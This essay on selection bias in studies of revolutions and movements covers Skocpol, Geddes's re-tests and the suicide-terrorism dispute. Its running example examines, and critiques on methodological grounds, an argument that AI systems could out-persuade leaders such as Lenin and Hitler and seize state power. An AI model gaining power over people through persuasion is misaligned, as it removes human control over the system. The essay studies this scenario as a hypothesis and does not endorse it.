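# Selecting on the dependent variable in historical studies of revolutions and movements

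## What it means to choose cases by their outcome

Selecting on the dependent variable means choosing which cases to study by their outcome. "Dependent variable" is the statistical term for what a study tries to explain. For example, a researcher who wants to know why revolutions happen might collect several revolutions, look for what they have in common and conclude that the common features are causes. The problem is that the researcher has looked only at places where a revolution occurred. Political scientists began to press this objection in the late 1980s, mainly against studies of revolution, war and economic growth. It applies equally to much reasoning outside universities, from business advice to official inquiries after a disaster.

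One argument about artificial intelligence is based on a few political leaders, including Lenin and Hitler, who started with small followings and ended up ruling large states, in large part through persuasion and organisation. According to this argument, AI systems may come to persuade people better than any of these leaders could, so an AI system could gain power as they did.

An argument about how gifted persuaders win control of a state can get the history right and still be flawed because it leaves out those who failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten have succeeded. The gift would look like a great advantage if twenty gifted persuaders had tried, but a minor one if ten thousand had, since something else must then have separated the ten from the rest. The success rate of people without the gift also matters, since ten in ten thousand would be impressive if they managed only one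 in a million. We can't learn either figure from biographies of the ten winners, however detailed.

### The terms, on one example

Critics of choosing cases by their outcome often cite Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), a study of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Skocpol wanted to explain social revolutions, which she defined as rapid, basic changes in a society's state and class structures, carried out in part through revolts from below. The sociologist Colin Beck notes in *Revolutions Against the State* that this is the most influential definition in the field. In Skocpol's study, the *outcome*, or dependent variable, is whether such a revolution occurs.

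An *explanatory factor* is something the researcher thinks may cause the outcome. Skocpol linked several in a chain, which the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) sets out in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. A foreign military threat pushes state officials into reforms that the dominant class opposes. If that class has its own economic base and a share of political power, its opposition splits the elite. If peasant villages are also cohesive and free of daily supervision by landlords, the peasants use the split to rebel, and revolution follows.

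A *case* is an instance of a class of events that a theory defines. The French Revolution becomes a case only once a scholar says what it is a case of. Skocpol treats it as a case of social revolution, but another scholar might treat the same years as a case of state bankruptcy. Levy, in *Case Studies*, gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis, one aspect of which is a case of coercive diplomacy and another a case of crisis management. Until scholars settle what France is a case of, they cannot say which other countries belong in the same class.

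The *population* is the full set of cases to which a claim applies. Geddes calls it the universe of cases, and she thinks identifying it and measuring the variables are the two tasks crucial to testing any hypothesis. For a claim about social revolutions, the population might be every state since 1789, only agrarian monarchies, or only states under foreign pressure. Scholars disagree about how to define it, and much of the dispute over Geddes's own tests of Skocpol is about this choice.

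Within the population, France, Russia and China are *positive cases*, in which the outcome occurred. A *negative case* is one in which it could have occurred but did not. Skocpol used a few, including Prussia in the early nineteenth century and Japan in the late nineteenth. Both faced military threats at least as severe as France's, but their dominant classes lacked the independent economic base to obstruct reform, the elites held together, and no revolution followed. A society with no state to overthrow is an *irrelevant case*. Social revolution could not have occurred there, so its absence is no evidence for or against Skocpol's argument. James Mahoney and Gary Goertz later proposed a rule, the possibility principle, for distinguishing negative cases from irrelevant ones.

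A study selects on the dependent variable if it picks France, Russia and China because each had a revolution. Geddes objects that this choice yields "only half the information needed", because it can show what countries with revolutions share but not whether other countries lack it. If foreign threats were just as common in countries without revolutions, the threats would explain little. Skocpol's contrasting cases meet part of the objection, and Geddes credits her with a more sophisticated design than the studies of economic growth that Geddes also criticises.

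The fault varies in degree. In a *no-variance design*, every case has the same outcome, as in a study of revolutions alone. *Truncation* keeps only the cases above or below some level of the outcome. A study limited to countries that came at least close to revolution would be truncated, because it excludes the calmer ones but still includes cases with different outcomes. Either design can produce *selection bias*, a term that Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, reserve for systematic error, the kind a method should be expected to produce on average. A particular study of successes may well reach the right answer. Geddes likewise notes that a relationship found among selected cases may hold for the whole population, but nobody can assume that it does.

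### Deliberate selection and survivorship

Skocpol chose her cases, but often the failures are missing from the historical record before a researcher can choose any. This is survivorship bias, and it needs a different remedy from selection by the researcher.

In *Determining What to Observe*, a chapter of their textbook *Designing Social Inquiry*, King, Keohane and Verba (1994) distinguish bias that the investigator induces from bias "induced by the world". Their example of the first kind is Michael Porter's 1990 study of competitive advantage among nations. Although he could have picked others, Porter picked ten countries that already competed successfully in a range of industries, or were showing signs of doing so, and then asked what made for success.

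Selection bias can also arise because only some cases survive. Europe had some five hundred more or less independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. A study that compares England, France and Spain to learn how states form therefore covers only survivors, when most of these units disappeared. The historian Charles Tilly made this point. Art history offers a plainer example. Some cultures carved in stone and others in wood, which rotted, and some European scholars underrated early African sculpture because so much of it was gone.

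One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a complete search of the existing records would fix the problem. It would have fixed Porter's, since information on less competitive countries was available, but it would not help with the wooden sculpture. King, Keohane and Verba stress that even a full census can suffer from selection. Their example is the Liberal Party of New York, which tended not to endorse candidates in districts where it expected to lose. An analyst who included every endorsement the party ever made would still overestimate its support.

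In the large area between the two, institutions determine which cases people see. In *Thinking Clearly with Data*, Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler (2021) describe doctors who blame back pain on bulging spinal discs. In one study of people referred for scans, about two-thirds of the back-pain patients had such a disc problem. But in another study, about two-thirds of people without back pain had bulging or herniated discs. People with healthy backs seldom come in, so the doctors left them out without deciding to.

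The argument from historical persuaders probably suffers from both deliberate selection and survivorship. Whoever makes it picks famous winners, which is easy to correct in principle. But a more careful author who looked for the losers would still run into survivorship, because a man who takes over a state leaves archives and attracts biographers, while one whose movement broke up after a year may have left only a police file or nothing at all. For the European states, King, Keohane and Verba recommend listing the units that existed in 1500 and following each one forward, whatever became of it. The same could be done for political movements, provided that somebody recorded them before it was clear who would win.

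### Where the critique came from

Concern about selecting cases by their outcome arose in statistics before it did in history or political science. Collier and Mahoney trace it to econometrics and research on evaluating social programmes, particularly James Heckman's 1976 and 1979 papers on how estimates are affected when selection into a sample is related to the outcome. The political scientist Christopher Achen published a book on the problem in 1986.

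Three years later Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, applied this criticism to a body of historical work. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it, and several scholars had concluded from close studies of international crises that the standard theory of deterrence failed. But an acute crisis occurs only when deterrence has already failed at an earlier stage. When a threat was so credible that the other side never moved, there was no crisis, so these studies left the case out. Achen and Snidal judged the resulting tests "so biased as to be useless", though the same abstract calls case studies essential to theory building.

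Geddes applied the point to comparative politics, the study of how countries differ. She observed that graduate students all learn in statistics courses not to select on the dependent variable, but few remember why. She checked well-regarded studies of growth, revolution and inflation, testing each against more cases or more years. King, Keohane and Verba then made it a rule that research designs must allow the outcome to vary. They thought the rule almost too obvious to print, but added that many studies in the literature ignored it, including some that tried to explain the onset of revolutions by looking only at revolutions.

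Warnings against choosing cases by their outcome concern different mistakes. The statistical result applies to truncated samples, where a real cause will usually look weaker than it is. Geddes was mainly worried about the opposite error, in which a trait that all the chosen cases happen to share is mistaken for a cause. Geddes's concern matters more for the argument about persuaders, whose author has studied only winners and takes the gift they share as the reason they won.

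The critique made choosing cases by their outcome less respectable among scholars. Panzano, in *Barbara Geddes, a Master of Comparative Politics*, writes that the practice went from being the norm in political science to being harshly criticised, though later methodologists took a more nuanced view. Collier and Mahoney were already urging some restraint in 1996. They accepted the core of the warning but thought parts of the discussion had confused more than they clarified, and they pointed out that selection bias is only one of many problems a study can have.

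### Why scholars go on studying successes

Researchers have decent reasons to choose cases by their outcome. Revolutions are rare, and random sampling, the standard statistical remedy for biased selection, works badly with few cases. King, Keohane and Verba show this with three countries that score high, medium and low on the outcome, when the researcher can study only two. Only the pair of high and low avoids a lopsided choice, so a random draw produces a lopsided pair two times in three. A random draw might also miss the French Revolution, and few readers would want a theory of revolution that had never been tested on it.

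Researchers also choose cases by their outcome because each case takes a long time to study. Judging how autonomous peasant villages were in just one country requires long work in the sources, often in another language. Geddes concedes that this would make it nearly impossible to test Skocpol's argument rigorously on many randomly chosen countries. Successful revolutions also tend to have a richer literature.

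Beck (2017), in *The Comparative Method in Practice*, examined 148 comparative studies of revolution published in English between 1970 and 2009 and found that most gave no explicit justification for their cases. The rest cited reasons such as historical importance and available data. A few scholars deliberately sought out failures. Robert Dix argued in 1984 that scholars must compare triumphs with the "more numerous" failed attempts to see what the failures lacked. D. E. H. Russell drew random samples of successful and unsuccessful rebellions in 1974, which Beck describes as a rare example of structured sampling.

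So the field studies more than successful revolutions. A companion study, Beck (2018), *The Structure of Comparison in the Study of Revolution*, counts 203 events in the same literature, including failed or unfinished revolutions and places where no revolutionary struggle took place. The Nicaraguan Revolution of 1979 was the most studied, and it has recently received much more attention than the "great" revolutions. Beck's count leaves out books and articles on a single revolution, so a reader who takes examples from those will see a different selection of cases.

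Not every comparison is meant as a test. Skocpol and Somers (1980), in *Uses of Comparative History in Macrosocial Inquiry*, distinguish comparisons used to find causes from those used to show a theory at work in several settings and those used to show what is peculiar to each country. How cases should be chosen depends on the purpose. Geddes herself calls studies of selected cases ideal for working out how something comes about and for suggesting what might have caused it, but she objects when authors then treat the suggestion as tested.

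### The order of work

Anyone making or judging a historical argument of this kind can take the questions in a fixed order. The order matters because you can't meaningfully count failures until you have defined failure.

1. Identify the claim. "A small movement can take over a state" needs one good example; "persuasive leaders usually succeed" needs a great deal more.
2. Define the population: who counts as having made a bid for power, over what period and in what sort of state.
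3. Choose failed cases from that population, leaving out those in which success was never possible.
4. Count the attempts, with some allowance for those that left no trace.
5. Compare successes with failures, to see whether the supposed cause is really more common among the successes.
6. Only then ask whether the result carries over to a new kind of actor, such as an AI system, which may differ from every leader in the population.

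## What a set of successes can and cannot show

To judge whether gifted persuaders tend to win power, a researcher needs to know whether a gifted persuader led each movement and whether the movement gained power. Each movement then belongs in one of four cells of a table. In an invented population of 1,000 movements, 20 gained power, 18 of them under gifted persuaders. An author who has studied only those 20 can fill in the column for movements that gained power, but does not know how many of the other 980 had gifted persuaders as leaders.

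| | Gained power | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gifted persuader | 18 | ? |
| No gifted persuader | 2 | ? |
| Total | 20 | 980 |

Finding a gifted persuader in 18 of 20 successful movements is evidence that the gift helps only if such persuaders were less common in the failed movements. The gift may be common among people who lead movements, since a poor speaker would struggle to attract even the first hundred followers. Suppose that 882 of the 980 failed movements also had a gifted persuader. Then 900 movements had one and 18 of them won, a success rate of 2%. Of the 100 movements without one, 2 won, which is also 2%, so the gift made no difference to the success rate.

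Now suppose that only 98 of the failures had a gifted persuader. Then 116 movements had one, and 18 of those (about 15.5%) succeeded. Of the other 884, only 2 (about 0.2%) succeeded. Movements with a gifted persuader succeeded at nearly seventy times the rate of the rest.

| | If the gift was common among failures | If the gift was rare among failures |
|---|---|---|
| Won, with gift | 18 | 18 |
| Won, without gift | 2 | 2 |
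| Failed, with gift | 882 | 98 |
| Failed, without gift | 98 | 882 |
| Success rate with gift | 2% | 15.5% |
| Success rate without gift | 2% | 0.2% |

The same 20 winners appear in both columns. A gift for persuasion could even have reduced a movement's chance of success. If 970 of the 980 failures had a gifted persuader, movements with one succeeded 1.8% of the time (18 out of 988) and movements without one 17% of the time (2 out of 12), but the 20 biographies would be the same.

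### From the share of winners to the chance of winning

It is easy to confuse two probabilities here. The probability of the gift given success is the share of winners who had it, 18 out of 20 or 90%. The probability of success given the gift is the share of gifted persuaders who won, and this is what anyone needs who wants to know how far the gift will carry its next owner. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, connects the two:

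P(success given gift) = P(gift given success) × P(success) ÷ P(gift)

If the gift was common among failures, 90% of all 1,000 movements had it, and the rule gives 0.9 × 0.02 ÷ 0.9 = 0.02. If it was rare among failures, 11.6% of all movements had it, and the rule gives 0.9 × 0.02 ÷ 0.116, or about 0.155. Biographies of the winners supply only the first 0.9, the share of successes that had the gift. The researcher has to get P(success) by counting attempts, and P(gift) by measuring how common the gift was among all of them.

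Rearranging the rule shows that a trait raises the chance of success only if it is more common among successful movements than among all movements. Someone who reads that nine in ten successful founders were charismatic can ask how many founders in general are charismatic. If the answer is also about nine in ten, the statistic is no evidence that charisma helps. If it is nearer one in ten, the statistic is impressive. A rough guess is often enough to tell these cases apart.

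### How truncation hides a real cause

Success can be a matter of degree, as with government performance or economic growth, and a researcher may keep only the cases above some level. Collier and Mahoney illustrate the effect of this truncation with made-up data on regional governments in several countries. They borrow the variables from Robert Putnam's *Making Democracy Work*, which explained the performance of Italian regional governments by the "civicness" of their regions, roughly how much people take part in civic life. Across the full set of governments, each extra point of civicness goes with 0.77 extra points of performance. Among governments that score 120 or more on performance, the slope drops to 0.18.

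A sample of successful governments includes those in low-civicness regions only when other factors greatly improved their performance. On Collier and Mahoney's line for all cases, a region that scores 150 on civicness has a predicted performance of 131, so its government can do somewhat worse than predicted and still reach the cutoff of 120. A region that scores 50 has a predicted performance of 54, so its government reaches the cutoff only if other factors, such as a rich economy or an exceptional administration, lift it at least 66 points above the prediction. The low-civicness governments in the sample therefore do nearly as well as the high-civicness ones, and civicness seems hardly to matter.

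The same would happen with persuaders if a researcher ranked the winners by how much power they gained. A leader with only a modest talent for speaking would make the list only if he also had a lost war or a collapsing state to exploit. The weaker speakers among the winners would therefore tend to be the luckier ones, and talent would look less important than it was.

Choosing cases by the explanatory factor does not have this effect. Suppose the researcher keeps every region that scores 100 or more on civicness, however its government performs. At each level of civicness, the sample still includes some governments that did better than predicted and some that did worse, so the errors balance out and the expected slope stays at 0.77. This holds only if the relationship is a straight line. If civicness mattered a lot up to a score of 100 and little above it, a sample of high scorers would show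 only the flat part.

Collier and Mahoney advise researchers who are mainly interested in high performers to choose cases that score very high on a suspected cause, which should bring in plenty of high performers, and then to include that cause in the analysis. This works only if the outcome does not itself affect the cause and the analysis does not omit other important causes. The first condition is hard to meet when studying persuaders, because people tend to judge a leader's gift for persuasion partly by what he achieved. A list of "great persuaders" drawn up today is therefore likely to be a list of leaders who succeeded. A safer list would use judgements that contemporaries made before the result was known.

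Collier and Mahoney think the bias matters even to a historian who only wants to understand why one successful movement did better than another. They take two governments from their truncated sample, one near the bottom and one near the top, which also differ widely in civicness. The flattened line predicts only a small gap between the two, so a researcher who relied on it would attribute the difference mainly to other factors. But both governments lie the same distance above the full line, so civicness accounts for the whole gap. A historian who compared just these two governments would probably notice the contrast in civicness and get the right answer. Over many such pairs from the truncated sample, though, the link between civicness and performance would on average look too weak.

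Truncation leads a statistical analyst to underestimate the effect of a single explanatory factor, and it usually, but not always, does the same when there are several. The error from a poor choice of cases varies, but it can be very large. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) compared rules for selecting cases in qualitative comparative research and found that the best came almost a hundred times closer to the true average effect than the worst. Even the best rules were less reliable when the outcome was a simple yes or no, so research on whether revolutions occur is among the harder applications.

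### When every case has the same outcome

In a no-variance design, every case has the same outcome, so there is no slope to flatten. Geddes noticed that two careless analysts could draw opposite conclusions from the same successes, neither of them justified. One runs a regression, sees that the shared factor explains none of the differences among the successes, and concludes that it has no effect, while the other sees the factor in every success and concludes that it is the cause. With the 20 invented winners, the first analyst would dismiss persuasion and the second would think it was the reason they won power, but neither would know how many failed movements also had it.

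Collier and Mahoney think King, Keohane and Verba go too far in rejecting outright any design in which every case has the same outcome. They note that *Designing Social Inquiry* later allows that such a study may be a useful first step. They also think critics of these designs confuse the lack of a comparison, which is the fault of a study of revolutions alone, with selection bias. The statistical work on selection bias deals with analyses that relate differences in a cause to differences in an outcome, and a study of revolutions alone includes no such analysis.

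Collier and Mahoney give some reasons for studying only successes. Where scholars know little about an outcome, close study of one or two cases may teach them how to define and measure it, while a hurried study of fifty countries may not. A set of successes can also show that a factor isn't necessary. If two of the 20 successful movements had no gifted persuader, then movements can succeed without one, and researchers don't need a failed movement to establish that. Researchers can also reason about what would have happened if a factor had been absent, although an imagined failure is weaker evidence than a real one. They would still include a contrast wherever possible, even a brief one alongside a long study of the main cases.

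They add that a lack of variance in the cause is just as harmful as a lack of variance in the outcome. Suppose a researcher studies only movements with gifted persuaders and finds that all of them split into factions. The researcher can't conclude that gifted persuaders cause splits, because movements with unpersuasive leaders might split just as often. Truncation, by contrast, distorts a slope only when the researcher selects on the outcome.

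### Why closer study does not cure the bias

Historians can reply that they infer causes by following events inside each case, reading letters and minutes to see who persuaded whom and what happened next, rather than by tallying the features that successes share. Political scientists call this within-case analysis, and it is often the best evidence of how one event led to another. Collier and Mahoney take the reply seriously but conclude that within-case analysis does not remove selection bias.

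Their argument rests on how the cases were selected. The high performers include too many governments that did well because of unusual extra help. Close study of such a government will reveal that help in detail, and the account may well be correct, but civicness still didn't play its normal part there. The selected cases remain an unusual group, however good the work on each one.

Close study brings its own danger, which "Insights and Pitfalls: Selection Bias in Qualitative Research" calls "complexification based on extreme cases". Researchers who know their cases well are good at finding new and complicated explanations. When the cases are extreme, what they find is likely to be the rare combination of circumstances that made them extreme, and they go wrong if they apply it to the whole range of cases. A biographer who finds that a leader won through oratory, a bank failure and a rival's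 illness may be right about that leader, but it doesn't follow that bids for power in general depend on such combinations.

Collier and Mahoney suspect that the choice of cases biased Porter's study of ten competitive nations, but they disagree with King, Keohane and Verba about what was wrong with it. Porter wanted to explain why particular industries succeed or fail, and he included unsuccessful ones, so his outcome did vary. But all his industries were in those ten countries. Anything that makes a whole economy competitive would have been present nearly everywhere he looked, and he would have tended to miss it. Porter concluded that each nation's problems, and the best ways of addressing them, are unique. Collier and Mahoney think his choice of countries may have made him more likely to reach that conclusion.

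Collier and Mahoney find a milder case in a 1974 study of American deterrence by Alexander George and Richard Smoke, which covered almost entirely crises where deterrence had failed. George and Smoke found processes more complex than the standard theory allowed for, and at a couple of points they presented this as evidence that the theory was too simple. But even if the theory were correct, the cases where deterrence failed would be the ones with unusual complications, so finding complications there is a poor test of it. Collier and Mahoney nonetheless call the book a splendid study and accept that scholars who want to understand how deterrence fails have reason to concentrate on failures.

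When a researcher finds a special combination of causes in extreme cases, the finding may be an effect of the selection, or causes may really work differently at the extreme. For example, persuasion might matter little in a movement's first years but enormously once the state is close to collapse. Collier and Mahoney did not know of a reliable way for qualitative researchers to tell these possibilities apart, and they asked for one.

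### The dispute over suicide terrorism

*The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (Pape 2003) set off one of the best-documented arguments about this fault. The political scientist Robert Pape wanted to explain why suicide attacks had become more common. He searched a database of world news for every suicide attack between 1980 and 2001 and found 188, all but nine of which belonged to 16 organised campaigns. Every campaign was against a democracy, and a main aim of each was to make that democracy withdraw military forces from land the attackers regarded as their home. The most active group was the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, with 75 attacks. Their ideology had Marxist-Leninist elements, which is evidence against the common view that religious fanaticism explains such attacks. Pape concluded that suicide terrorism is a strategy for coercing democracies, and he warned that occupying more countries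 might well produce more terrorists.

The outcome in Robert Pape's study is the use of suicide attacks, so all 188 attacks in it are positive cases. In *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008) asked what these cases could show about the effect of occupation. They counted 178 of the 188 attacks, or 94.7%, as responses to occupation. This is the probability of occupation given a suicide attack. A government deciding whether to station troops abroad needs to know the probability of suicide tactics given occupation and compare it with the probability without occupation. The difference between these two probabilities is the *attributable risk*.

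Pape put the total number of terrorist incidents in the period at about 4,155, of which 3,967 were not suicide attacks. He had not recorded how many of those 3,967 were responses to occupation, so Ashworth and colleagues tried the two extremes. If none were, then all 178 attacks over occupation were suicide attacks, compared with 10 of the 3,977 others, and the attributable risk is close to its maximum of 1. If all were, then 178 of the 4,145 attacks over occupation were suicide attacks, about 4%, compared with all 10 of the others, and the attributable risk is −0.957. They give the range as −0.957 to 0.944, although by their own formula the upper end should be about 0.997. With either upper figure, Pape's data are consistent with occupation nearly always leading terrorists to use suicide attacks, and also with occupation making such attacks much less likely.

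They made a similar point about religion, where the error would run in the other direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10 extreme religious groups, all of which use suicide attacks, and 990 other groups, of which 40 do. Then 40 of the 50 groups that use suicide attacks are not religious, and a study of those 50 alone would suggest that religion hardly matters. Yet every religious group uses the tactic, compared with about 4% of the rest. So the prominence of the Tamil Tigers showed that groups could use suicide attacks without a religious motive, but not that religion had little effect.

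Pape rejected the charge in a published reply. *How (not) to study suicide terrorism* (2021), a blog post on the dispute, quotes his main defence: "There is no such thing as sample bias in collecting a universe." He argued that he had collected every suicide attack and so had not taken a sample. He granted that leaving out campaigns that never happened limited what he could claim, but he thought his claims stayed within that limit. In a longer extract in Good Authority's *reassessing the reassessment of the logic of suicide terrorism*, he says that he made no explicit effort to measure causal effects in the article, and that his 2005 book, *Dying to Win*, did compare cases with and without suicide terrorism.

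Pape's defence that he had a complete universe of suicide attacks does not answer the objection. In a rejoinder, Ashworth and colleagues agreed that his data were representative of suicide attacks, but argued that these were the wrong population for a question about what occupation does. When Pape repeated his claim in the Los Angeles Times, in *What triggers the suicide bomber* (2010), he had more than 2,200 attacks to draw on, over ten times as many as in 2003. Adding attacks makes the estimate of the share linked to occupation more precise, but provides no information about cases without suicide attacks.

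Pape had also offered a statistical test in a letter to the *Chicago Maroon*, the University of Chicago's student newspaper. He noted that all 16 campaigns took place under occupation. If each campaign had a 50% chance of occurring under occupation, this would happen by chance less than once in 55,000 trials. But nobody had shown that half of the conflicts where terrorists might turn to suicide attacks involved occupation. If 95% of them did, all 16 campaigns would fall under occupation 44% of the time even with no causal link. The rejoinder mocked the test by imagining a medical examiner who finds that all 16 people who died last week drank water, assumes the same 50% chance and declares the result significant.

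Pape also said that occupation appeared to be a necessary condition, meaning that suicide campaigns never occur without it. Claims about necessary conditions follow somewhat different rules, but the critics doubted this one too. They imagined running his study in 1986, when Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, had carried out every suicide attack in his data up to then except one by an unidentified group. A researcher with the complete record would have thought Shia extremism necessary, and the Tamil Tigers' first suicide attack would have disproved this within a year. The critics also pointed to dozens of suicide attacks in Pakistan after 2003, against a state that was neither a democracy nor, on their reading, an occupier.

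The book is a better answer than the reply made it seem, though still a partial one. Wade and Reiter (2007), in *Does Democracy Matter*, describe its test, which covers 58 occupations by democracies. In nine of them there was a suicide campaign. Pape expected campaigns where the occupied people were in rebellion and differed in religion from the occupier. Wade and Reiter's account gives enough numbers to fill in all four cells:

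| | Suicide campaign | No suicide campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Rebellion and religious difference | 7 | 7 |
| One or both absent | 2 | 42 |

Campaigns occurred in half of the occupations with both conditions and in about 5% of the rest, which supports Pape's idea. But the table covers only occupations by democracies, so it can't show whether either occupation or democracy matters. Ashworth and colleagues also questioned how Pape had compiled the list. He defined occupation loosely enough to count the American presence in Saudi Arabia, which let him include Al Qaeda, but he left out Germany, Japan and South Korea, where American troops were stationed for the whole period. Adding occupations without campaigns would lower the rate.

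Wade and Reiter then ran a test in which regime type did vary. They examined every state in every year from 1980 to 2003, a total of 3,633 country-years, about 98% of which had no suicide attack. They found that democracies were generally no more likely than other states to suffer such attacks. Among states that were at least partly democratic, those with more minorities of a different religion at risk of discrimination or conflict had more attacks, but this relationship was weak. Country size and earlier experience of suicide attacks had larger effects.

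Other cross-national studies give more support to the claim about occupation. *A supply-side view of suicide terrorism* (2008) found that foreign occupation did predict suicide attacks, but that democracies were not more likely to be targets. Choi and Piazza (2015), in *Foreign Military Interventions and Suicide Attacks*, used data on 138 countries and found an effect only when outside forces intervened on the government's side with larger numbers of ground troops. The 2021 blog post, however, cites work by Michael Horowitz in which Pape's findings did not hold up in a wider set of cases. So Pape may have been largely right about occupation and wrong about democracy. Because both features were present in all 16 of his campaigns, he could not have determined from those campaigns which one mattered.

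Whether Pape's data are selected on the outcome also depends on the question. He also asked whether suicide campaigns win concessions, and those outcomes did vary. Of the 11 campaigns that had ended by 2001, he recorded some concession or negotiation in six and no change in five. For that question, the data lack a comparison with campaigns that used other methods. Similarly, a full list of terrorist attacks would help explain why some terrorists use suicide attacks but, as Ashworth and colleagues point out, not why groups turn to terrorism. Explaining that would require data on groups with similar grievances that never turned to terrorism.

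### Signs of the fault in a text

A reader can often spot the fault without knowing the history. These are common signs:

- The author says what share of the successes had some feature and never says what share of the failures had it.
- The title or opening pages define the cases by how they turned out, as in a book about "great revolutions" or "leaders who changed the world".
- When someone objects that failures are missing, the author answers with more successes, or with the assurance that the list of successes is complete.
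- A calculation of odds takes for granted how common the supposed cause is in general, as with a coin toss.
- The evidence that a leader had the decisive quality dates from after the victory.
- Every case turns out to have a complicated and unusual explanation, and the author then offers it as a lesson for cases of every kind.

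## Geddes's re-tests and the replies to them

The obvious way to test a claim drawn from successes is to apply it to a wider set of cases. Geddes did this for well-known arguments about economic growth, revolution and inflation. Six years later, Collier and Mahoney found problems with each of these tests, though they called this kind of test indispensable. Anyone who adds failed cases to someone else's study will face the same choices as Geddes and can make similar mistakes.

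### Labour repression and economic growth

In the 1970s and 1980s, many scholars tried to explain why a few developing countries had grown so fast. Geddes notes that they usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. The governments of all five had tightly controlled workers during the years of fastest growth, and the scholars concluded that this control had helped. Some thought a country needed it to attract foreign investment, others that exporters needed cheap and disciplined skilled labour. These reasons are plausible, but the argument also requires that slow-growing countries repressed labour less, which the scholars assumed without checking rigorously.

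To check the theory, Geddes first defined the population as all developing countries with capitalist or mixed economies, since the theory did not apply to communist ones. She left out rich oil exporters, countries with fewer than a million people and countries that had spent more than a third of the period in civil war, because these features could greatly affect growth for reasons unrelated to labour. She took growth rates from World Bank figures for national product per person from 1960 to 1982. No standard measure of labour repression existed, so she devised a four-point score using the US State Department's reports on human rights.

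| Score | Unions and strikes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free unions, legal and fairly frequent strikes, workers active in politics | India, Jamaica, Venezuela |
| 2 | Free unions, but strikes restricted or rare, or violence that curtails workers' rights | Colombia, Zimbabwe, Malaysia |
| 3 | Unions tied to the government or ruling party, strikes heavily regulated, violence no more than moderate | South Korea, Brazil, Pakistan |
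| 4 | Unions illegal or fully controlled, strikes severely restricted or absent, or very severe violence | Chile (1973–79), Syria, Benin |

Geddes then compared repression with growth in four sets of countries. The r-squared in the next table is the share of the differences in growth that a straight line through the data accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Countries | Relationship between repression and growth | r-squared |
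|---|---|---|
| The five usually studied | None, since all five have fairly high repression | Not given |
| Seven in East Asia | More repression goes with faster growth | 0.56 |
| The developing world | Slightly negative | 0.07 |
| Developing countries at least as advanced as South Korea | No straight-line relationship | 0.01 |

A specialist who knew only East Asia would have had decent evidence for the theory. But East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing countries by region came close to choosing them by outcome, even if the specialist never looked at a growth rate. In the wider set of countries, slow-growing ones repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones.

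Geddes tested the more advanced countries separately because some versions of the theory applied only to countries that had reached a certain stage of industrialisation. The figure of 0.01 appears only in her working paper, and the published article has the same graph without it. The points on the graph suggest a curve, with the fastest growth at moderate repression, but this may only be because Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan all fall in that range. When Geddes lowered the cutoff to include a few more countries, the curve became much weaker. She did not claim to have refuted the theory, since comparing only two variables can miss a relationship that would appear after controlling for other causes.

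Selection bias from truncation should weaken a relationship, but Collier and Mahoney noticed that this one was much stronger among the fast-growing East Asian countries than in the wider set. They found it hard to believe that selection bias, in this statistical sense, explained the result. This objection matters less for the studies of the five usual countries, which did not estimate a slope. Collier and Mahoney agree that an explanation of fast growth needs slow-growing countries for comparison.

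They also questioned which countries belonged in the wider set. The claim in the literature covered both more developed countries building industry for their home market and exporters at any level of development. Geddes's test of the advanced countries left out poorer exporters, apparently including Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines, three of her seven East Asian cases. If she had dropped those three from the East Asian set too, the strong correlation there would have depended entirely on Malaysia, the only remaining country with a lower repression score.

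Collier and Mahoney also objected to Geddes's treatment of Chile and Argentina, which she counted as countries with heavy repression and low growth. In their reading, strong labour movements came first and helped to cause a severe crisis, which then led to both repression and years of poor growth. If so, the two countries fit the theory, because weak control over labour preceded the low growth. They thought the same was true of Uruguay. Geddes's scoring rule lends the objection some force. Where repression had changed sharply, she scored the more recent regime, so Chile received a 4 for a dictatorship that began in 1973, although 13 of the 22 years over which growth was measured came before it.

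Collier and Mahoney thought that adding the three missing exporters and recoding these three South American countries would produce a substantial positive correlation among the advanced countries. They offered this as an impression, without recalculating the correlation, and called the overall result ambiguous. Their recoding is also weak because they reconsidered only the countries that fitted the theory badly. A fair revision would apply the same rule to every country, including any fast grower that had a strong labour movement before the repression began.

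### Skocpol's theory and her cases

Geddes's test of Skocpol has received more attention, and it is closer to the question of who wins power. In *France, Russia, China*, an article published three years before *States and Social Revolutions*, Skocpol argued that peasants in agrarian societies nearly always had enough grievances to rebel, so grievances could not explain why only a handful of these societies had social revolutions. She looked instead for what made a state lose control.

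Her theory is about what she called agrarian bureaucracies, in which a partly bureaucratic state and a landed upper class control the peasants together. The state relies on the landlords to help collect taxes, and they rely on its force to collect rents. When rivals abroad modernise, the state has to pay for a better army, but it can't get much more money from the peasants, and most reforms that would raise revenue cut into the landlords' privileges.

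The outcome then depends on whether the landlords can obstruct the reforms. They could in France, and in China after the Taiping Rebellion of the mid-nineteenth century. Russia's landlords were too dependent on the state, so the elite held together after defeat in the Crimean War, and from the 1890s the government pushed through rapid industrialisation. Skocpol thought Russia might have modernised as Germany did if it had stayed out of the First World War, but the war overwhelmed the state.

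Skocpol argued that organised revolutionaries could have a great effect only after the state had collapsed in a country whose peasant villages could act on their own, and that even then the effect was not always the one they had planned. If she is right, a biography of Lenin that attributes 1917 to his gifts leaves out the conditions that let him use them.

She supported the theory with contrasting cases, which Geddes arranged by the two conditions. A dash means the comparison did not involve the villages.

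| Case | Elite | Peasant villages | Social revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1789 | Split | Autonomous | Yes |
| Russia, 1917 | Split, after defeat in war | Autonomous | Yes |
| China, areas under Communist control | Split | Autonomous | Yes |
| Prussia, early nineteenth century | United | – | No |
| Japan, late nineteenth century | United | – | No |
| Russia after the Crimean War | United | – | No |
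| Britain, 1640–60 | Split | Dependent on landlords | No |
| Germany, 1848 | Split | Dependent on landlords | No |

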